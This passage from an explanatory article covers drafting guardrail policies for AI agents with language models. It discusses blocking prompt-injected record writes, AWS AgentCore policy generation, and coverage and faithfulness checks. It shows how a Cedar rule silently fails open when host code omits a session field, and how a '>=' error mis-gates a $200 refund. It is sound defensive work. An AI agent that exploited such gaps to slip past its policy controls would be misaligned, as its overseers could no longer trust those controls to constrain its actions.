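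The generated policies come close to that. Among runs in which the agent tried to add something to a patient's record, the policies blocked all 99 that used manipulative prompts, but also 253 of the 259 on ordinary tasks. Two rules that require the user to confirm each change blocked the most calls. Perhaps the agents would have asked for confirmation if a live system had stopped them, but a replay can't show this. Of the 29 published rules that blocked anything, 15 came from the policy text and 14 came from the other team's existing server code, which a model had transcribed separately.

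The published policies omit the parts of the document that would need a classifier, including four of its eight sections. Many of the remaining rules depend on facts that host code works out. One of the confirmation rules looks roughly like this:

```text
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "post_observation" &&
  context has session &&
  context.session.pending_write_confirmed == false
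};
```

Host code determines whether the agent restated the patient's details and the user agreed. If that code leaves out `session`, the `forbid` doesn't apply, and the change goes through because the policy set begins with a policy that permits everything. The system blocks actions when the engine crashes, but a missing optional field doesn't crash it. The hard critic would accept this rule because its syntax is valid and it fits the schema.

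AWS sells a similar drafting service. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, it checks each draft against the tools' schema and uses automated reasoning to look for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The programming reference, *BedrockAgentCoreControl / Client / list_policy_generation_assets*, lists seven findings. A draft can be valid, invalid or not translatable, and it can allow everything, allow nothing, deny everything or deny nothing. The "not translatable" label is useful if it stops the service from inventing a weak substitute for a rule like "give no legal advice". The service also returns the English passage each draft came from, so a reviewer can compare the two.

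AWS also lets developers log a policy's decisions without enforcing them. It has more recently extended drafting to Dogwood, according to *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Dogwood lacks Cedar's formal analysis, so a drafted version of Rule 3 presumably gets fewer automatic checks than one of Rule 2.

### Facts the policy text leaves out

A draft can match the English and still fail because of how the company stores its data. Sapien's generator, for example, wrote the rule that expected "London Luxury Hotel" because it has no access to the data. Other drafts left out a lookup tool that the agent needed, even though the generator checks, among other things, whether the policy permits such tools and whether the syntax is valid.

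Tiffany and colleagues deliberately withhold the data from the policy generator, because an attacker could have planted instructions in the data. They have to accept this limitation because Sapien writes a new policy for every task and nobody reviews it. The shop could write its rules once, so it could show the model a few trusted sample records and have a developer test the result. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that models can now write detailed policies "without humans writing or auditing" them. That seems reasonable for a personal assistant, given how few tasks Sapien caused its agents to fail. It is riskier for a shop, where one wrong rule would apply to every customer.

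### Checking in both directions

Palumbo and colleagues say that translating English into FORGE's Datalog carries no formal guarantee. The model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or get a condition wrong. They recommend checking the rules for coverage, meaning that every requirement in the text has at least one rule, and for faithfulness, meaning that the text justifies every rule. The shop's draft would fail on coverage if it had no rule for card numbers, and on faithfulness if it limited customers to one refund a month, a limit that no policy mentions.

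In their example, the policy forbids external messages that untrusted input has influenced and that contain sensitive data. Each of the Datalog rule's three conditions, `ExternalSend`, `Tainted` and `HasSecret`, matches a phrase in the English. But a reviewer who compares only the names will miss a mistake in how another rule defines `Tainted`. A failed check can also reveal a problem in the original policy, since a model can't translate an ambiguous sentence correctly until somebody decides what it means.

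Anand and colleagues use examples instead. One model drafts a translation of the manual into logic, while another writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. Ordinary code compares these labels with the draft's verdicts. When they disagree, the first model can revise the draft or contest the label, and a third model settles any remaining disputes. The researchers acknowledge that agreement is evidence but not proof that the draft is right, because both models may have misread the manual in the same way.

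### A refund of exactly $200

Suppose a model translates Rule 2, "no refund above $200 without a human", like this:

```text
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount >= 200 && !context.approvedByHuman };
```

The comparison should be `>`. As written, the policy means "$200 or more", so a customer who returns a $200 coat has to wait for a human. This mistake is fairly harmless, but the opposite one would let through a refund that the shop wanted to review. People make such mistakes too, as in AWS's example of a $500 refund limit.

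| Check | Would it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | No. The policy is valid, and `amount` is a number. |
| AWS's tests for extreme policies | No. The policy blocks some refunds and not others. |
| Coverage | No. Rule 2 has a rule. |
| Faithfulness | Only if the reviewer compares "above" with `>=`. |
| Sample runs | Only if one has an unapproved refund of exactly $200 with the right label. |
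| Log-only trial | Only if such a refund comes up and somebody questions the logged block. |
| Solver comparison with a correct version | Yes. |

Sample runs are unlikely to catch the error by luck. If the second model wrote 20 unapproved refunds with random whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $400, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one was for exactly $200. The shop should tell the model to test amounts just below, at and just above every limit.

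The solver comparison needs a second version of the rule, which could come from a different model. If one draft uses `>=` and the other uses `>`, Cedar's analysis tool will find the refund on which they disagree:

```text
amount = 200, approvedByHuman = false
first draft: block      second draft: allow
```

The shop's lawyer can settle this without reading Cedar, by answering whether a refund of exactly $200 needs approval. If each model made this mistake 5% of the time and the errors were independent, both would make it once in 400 attempts. But two models may well misread a rule in the same way, especially if the English is vague. The method also requires a language as restricted as Cedar.

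Even two identical drafts can both be wrong about the data. If the refund tool records amounts in cents, `amount > 200` requires approval for anything above $2. Both models would probably write 200, the solver would find their drafts equivalent, and a lawyer would see nothing wrong. A log-only trial would expose the mistake almost immediately, because the log would show the policy blocking nearly every refund.
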